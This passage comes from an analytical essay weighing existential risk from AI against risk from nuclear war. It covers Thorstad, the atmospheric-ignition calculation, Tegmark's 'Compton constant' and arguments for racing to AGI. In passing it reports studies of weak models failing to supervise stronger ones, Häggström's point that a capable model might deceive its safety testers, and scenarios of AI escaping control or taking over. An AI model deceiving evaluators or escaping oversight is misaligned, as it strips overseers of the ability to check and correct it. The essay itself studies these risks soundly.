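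Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because they think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people reject. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk, a confident judgment about something they say nobody can estimate. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defended using forecasts of existential risk in policy. She works at Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts.

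### Thorstad's naming game

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written a long series of blog posts arguing that people exaggerate existential risks. He thinks some published estimates are too high by orders of magnitude. He describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern shifts to the dangers that are hardest to examine. The shift in concern from nuclear war to AI fits that description well.

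In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad criticizes what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which somebody who can't show that a claim is likely says it must have at least a 1% chance, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent claims with high stakes, such as that a dictator will torture everyone for a very long time, or that people will spend the future tied up and listening to Christmas carols. He would put the chance of the carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must be very unlikely, because they contradict one another.

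Thorstad mainly disputes the idea that existential risk is high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Parfit's argument for caring so much about extinction is strongest if something like this is true. Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the stakes of extinction from any cause, and does little to change the order of the risks. He agrees that even a 1% chance of human extinction this century would be frightening.

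The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that, before anyone has offered evidence, people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible. He wrote that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as neutral and make everyone else justify departing from it. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026), he says that people who dismiss AI risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk, and he finds both unreasonable.

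Chappell has the stronger argument on the first step of the AI case, because several large companies are trying to build a superintelligence, while no one is trying to bring about an eternity of carols. But Thorstad is right that the later steps need their own arguments. To cause extinction, a superintelligence would need to have bad aims, defeat the people who tried to stop it, and then kill everyone or let them die, and high stakes don't make any of that more likely.

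### Why ignorance can justify worry

The best reply to the charge of unequal evidence accepts that the evidence is unequal. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives the example of two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being one that always pays, and otherwise never pays. The player can't see the payouts, but the first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer. The player will most likely learn that the first machine never pays, and will still give the second a 10% chance of paying. A rational player will then prefer the second machine, despite having learned nothing in its favor.

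Nuclear war is like the machine with the model number. When Jonathan Schell wrote in 1982, a careful reader could have given nuclear extinction a substantial chance. Four decades of research on climate, crops and survival have since lowered estimates of that chance, while AI risk has had no comparable research. The example's author accepts an uncomfortable implication, that people who rank AI first should expect better evidence will probably make them look too worried.

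The result depends on the starting figure. One reader thought that about 99% of apparent threats to human survival would shrink to a 1% risk on closer study, and that the rest would turn out to be certain to kill everyone:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

An estimate of 2% for AI is a fifth of Ord's 10%, but still 20 times his 0.1% for nuclear war. The AI estimate would have to be below 0.1% to reverse the ranking. So the lack of evidence makes Ord's hundredfold ratio hard to defend, but it doesn't make it irrational to rank AI first.

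### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have already dealt with one fear that a new technology might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If each reaction released enough energy to heat the air around it, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

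Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a number, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The safety margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at around 116 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb. Reaching that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and in a fireball that big, another process would carry off still more energy.

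The report nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) says that the Trinity test of July 1945 went ahead despite this remaining doubt. But the report is dated 1946, so its call for further work came after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had put the question "really at rest", according to a Physics Forums post by undefined314.

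Skeptics of AI extinction can take some encouragement from this, because brilliant people worried that a new technology might end the world and the danger turned out not to exist. But the physicists assessed the danger using a theory of how it could happen and pessimistic assumptions, rather than dismissing it because no explosion had ever set the air on fire.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, wants AI companies to meet the same standard. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report from May 2025, describes his proposal that they calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. According to the report, Compton approved the test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Pearl Buck's 1959 article, the source of this story, gives the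 limit as about three in a million, about nine times as high.

Tegmark himself estimated the constant at about 90%. He and three students had tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in a set of games, including a debate and a game of hidden identities. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), reports that when the stronger side was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, the supervisor succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

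This is an attempt to measure the problem, but it is much weaker than the nitrogen calculation. Nitrogen reacts the same way in every explosion, while a result from one game may not carry over to another, let alone to a superintelligence. Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that AI systems now have "goals on their own", which would make them even harder to describe with a fixed constant. He is right that the companies have not shown their future systems to be safe to the standard of 1945, though he has not shown them to be dangerous to that standard either. Nobody yet knows how to do such a calculation.

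Häggström thinks the lack of a calculation counts against the companies, because they are the ones creating the risk. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but called for more research. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the end of the nitrogen report. He argues that safety tests can't settle the matter, since no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might deceive the testers.

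He also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, almost 7,000 times the limit in Buck's article. Häggström warns that companies could not treat 2% as an allowance for each new model, because the risks would add up. After 35 such releases, the chance of survival would be:

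0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

Many models have come out since GPT-4 without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence against a risk of 2% per model, because the chance of getting through 20 such releases would still be 67%.

### Today's arsenals and tomorrow's AI

Estimates of extinction risk from nuclear weapons often assume arsenals of about today's size, while estimates for AI assume systems that nobody has built. Carl Shulman, who himself prioritizes AI, raised this objection to Grilo's model. A comparison that allows for a century of development in AI should allow for the same in weapons.

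Nuclear weapons are clearly more dangerous than AI as the two technologies exist now, but the ranking may change over time. In *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, a discussion started by Eevee (2022), one participant considered nuclear war the biggest existential risk for the next one to three years, AI for years 4 to 20 (starting in 2026), and either AI or engineered pandemics for years 21 to 50. After that, the participant thought the biggest risk would probably be something nobody has thought of.

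A fair comparison of future weapons with future AI needs numbers that nobody has, but invented ones can show how much depends on them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an arms race this century produces arsenals that could threaten everyone, a 10% chance that a war then uses them, and a 10% chance that such a war causes extinction:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This happens to equal Ord's estimate for nuclear war. If each chance is 30%, the result is 2.7%, seven times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI but about a quarter of Ord's figure for AI. Future arsenals could therefore reverse the ranking for someone who thinks the risk from AI is modest, but probably not for someone who agrees with Ord.

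Factories that AI ran without people could also build warheads much faster than the Soviet Union did, so the arsenals most dangerous to humanity may come in the same future as the most dangerous AI. But a government might prefer to have those factories build drones or other weapons that it could use without inviting nuclear retaliation.

The objection works well against Grilo, whose calculation stops in 2050. It is weaker against Ord and the tournament's forecasters. They estimated both risks over the same long period and could account for bigger arsenals, although the superforecasters expected little growth by 2040.

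### Dangers nobody has thought of

People who rank AI first often say that a superintelligence could kill everyone in ways nobody has imagined. Estimates of nuclear risk seldom allow as much for unknown dangers. Grilo said his estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a global food shortage already included them, but one critic found this hard to believe.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't estimate catastrophic harm from AI properly because they can't list all the possible catastrophes. People also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes inventing disaster scenarios systematically and refining them. But as Thorstad's naming game illustrates, a longer list of scenarios can make AI seem more dangerous even if none of them is likely.

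Nuclear weapons have surprised experts too. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the reaction. The fallout caused radiation injuries and deaths. The error, a factor of 2.5, was larger than the smallest safety margin in the nitrogen calculation, although that calculation deliberately overstated the danger.

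Scientists did not begin to study nuclear winter seriously until the early 1980s, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. Research on the effects of a nuclear war is still far from finished. A UN-mandated scientific panel will report on these effects to the General Assembly in 2027, according to a May 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

One reply is that past tests limit how bad the remaining nuclear surprises could be. Governments exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, mostly before the 1963 test ban, with a total yield of about 440 megatons. That is over a third of what today's 12,187 warheads would release at 100 kilotons each. A hidden effect of the explosions themselves would probably have shown up by now. But nuclear winter would come from burning cities, and no test burned a modern city.

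A stronger reply is that an intelligent enemy would look for routes to extinction that people had missed, whereas a nuclear war could follow one only by accident. This is a good reason to allow more for unforeseen dangers from AI than from nuclear war, provided we already think AI might become such an enemy.

We can also see what happens if unknown routes to extinction add the same amount to both risks. The table shows how many times as dangerous AI would then be:

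| Added to each risk | Superforecasters' estimates | Ord's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.8 | 51 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.3 | 10 |

AI's lead shrinks quickly but never disappears. It probably shrinks less than this suggests, since the forecasters had presumably already made some allowance for surprises. To rank nuclear war first, someone would have to argue that it has more undiscovered routes to extinction than AI does, and it is hard to see why it would.

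### Does fear of AI distract from nuclear weapons?

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's harshest critics, argued in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that longtermism encourages people to treat enormous disasters as minor if humanity would eventually recover. If Torres is right, ranking nuclear war below AI could make a war that killed billions seem tolerable. Thorstad said in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that he wants people to spend more time and money on today's pressing problems.

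Some anti-nuclear campaigners have a narrower complaint. Melissa Parke runs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. She objected that new AI rules from the G7 and President Biden mentioned nuclear dangers only in passing (Parke, 2023). Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called for a shared understanding of AI's risks without mentioning its use in nuclear weapons. Governments have since partly addressed her complaint by promising human control over nuclear weapons in Seoul, Lima and Shenzhen, so worry about AI has also brought some attention to nuclear weapons.

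AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the related argument that films and headlines about a machine launching the missiles draw attention away from how AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. It says a machine launch won't happen soon. The article overstates AI's role when it links the fear of AI in nuclear decisions to the latest move of the Doomsday Clock. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January, the closest ever, it blamed growing hostility between major powers and listed AI as a "potential threat" alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology.

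The Doomsday Clock's new setting produced a wave of headlines, according to Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and this is some evidence against the charge of distraction. Shapira had the opposite complaint, and asked Daniel Holz, who chairs the group that sets the clock, why it doesn't put AI first.

People also neglected nuclear war for other reasons. In The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025), Mark Lynas and Ted Nordhaus complain that politicians, activists and philanthropists largely ignore nuclear winter, but they think climate change, not AI, gets too much attention by comparison. The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field because of doubts about its own program. Some people who rank AI first have also funded nuclear research.

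Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar charge in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about AI's existential risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about nuclear weapons, and their participants did not have to choose between causes as a donor with a fixed budget does. The ranking has probably moved some money and careers from nuclear work to AI, but there is little sign that it caused most of the neglect.

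### More like nuclear winter?

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the comparison itself. In a 2024 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that the Center for AI Safety's statement revives an early cold war picture of sudden, total disaster. They write that such thinking "drove some of the most dangerous dynamics" of the arms race (quoted from Stanford FSI's copy of the essay). When people expect a single event to decide everything, getting there first can seem worth almost any risk.

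They suggest nuclear winter as a better comparison, because it would be a chain of uncertain effects on systems that everyone depends on. They say AI has already started such chains through disinformation that weakens trust, algorithms that polarize people and fake media that damage democracy. Each can make the others worse, and a disaster could develop without a clear beginning.

The comparison is useful, but it doesn't obviously make AI less dangerous. Nuclear winter is the main reason anyone still takes nuclear extinction seriously, and it would follow a sudden attack, so a catastrophe can involve both a sudden event and a slow process. An AI takeover might likewise come after years of growing dependence. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack do show that policies aimed only at a single moment of takeover could miss a slower loss of control.

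### Should we build AI to escape nuclear danger?

Arturo Macías accepts that AI could be a serious risk to humanity but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do. Nuclear weapons already exist, he argues, and people can't manage them forever. He once hoped that trade, education and closer ties between national elites would slowly make war obsolete. Then Xi Jinping consolidated power and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine. Macías concluded that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons.

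He therefore wants artificial general intelligence as soon as possible. He thinks it could govern better than people do and would not favor one nation over another. AI could also help develop missile shields, cities that are harder to target, and food that would grow in a nuclear winter. In his view, humanity is so close to disaster that it should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

Macías also argues that nuclear war is more likely than AI to be what kills civilizations, because we see no sign of AI elsewhere in the galaxy. If AI often destroyed the civilizations that built it, he says, the AI would outlast them and spread through the galaxy. A reader replied that an AI expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from it, so we might see nothing until it was nearly here.

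The same reader agreed that safe superintelligence could one day end the danger from nuclear weapons, but would accept ten more years of nuclear risk to give researchers time to make AI safe. We can estimate what that decade would cost. 80,000 Hours' figures imply about 80 million expected deaths from nuclear war by 2100, or roughly 11 million per decade. As a share of eight billion people, that is:

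11 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.14%

Even if AI would end all nuclear danger at once, delaying it by ten years would prevent more deaths than it caused, provided the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.14 percentage points. A drop from 3% to 2.8% would be enough.

A delay would also postpone AI's other benefits, which matter more to the calculation than nuclear war does. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean another 60 million deaths, and would be worthwhile only if it lowered the extinction risk by about 0.9 percentage points. The best argument for hurrying is therefore medical, and it is close to Vitalik Buterin's reason for welcoming most technology.

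Macías also assumes that the AI would be trustworthy, which people who fear a takeover doubt. Even an AI that served one government faithfully might lead that government's rivals to start a preventive war. But a ban has nuclear dangers too. Eliezer Yudkowsky supports enforcing one even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Macías's argument is stronger over long periods. At Ord's rate of 0.1% a century, the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe within 10,000 years would be:

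1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is about the same as Ord's estimate for AI over the next century alone. If a safe superintelligence could permanently remove the nuclear danger, that would be a good reason to build one eventually, but not before anybody knows how to make it safe.

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from AI on similar grounds, because he hopes AI would save humanity from other threats. Ord's estimates could justify this, since they put the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 7% over the next century. But most of that risk comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and very little comes directly from nuclear war. Even with the indirect risks from great-power war, the nuclear share would probably be too small to justify a 2% risk from AI. To justify it on nuclear grounds alone, Macías would have to show that nuclear war is a far greater existential risk than Ord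 thinks.
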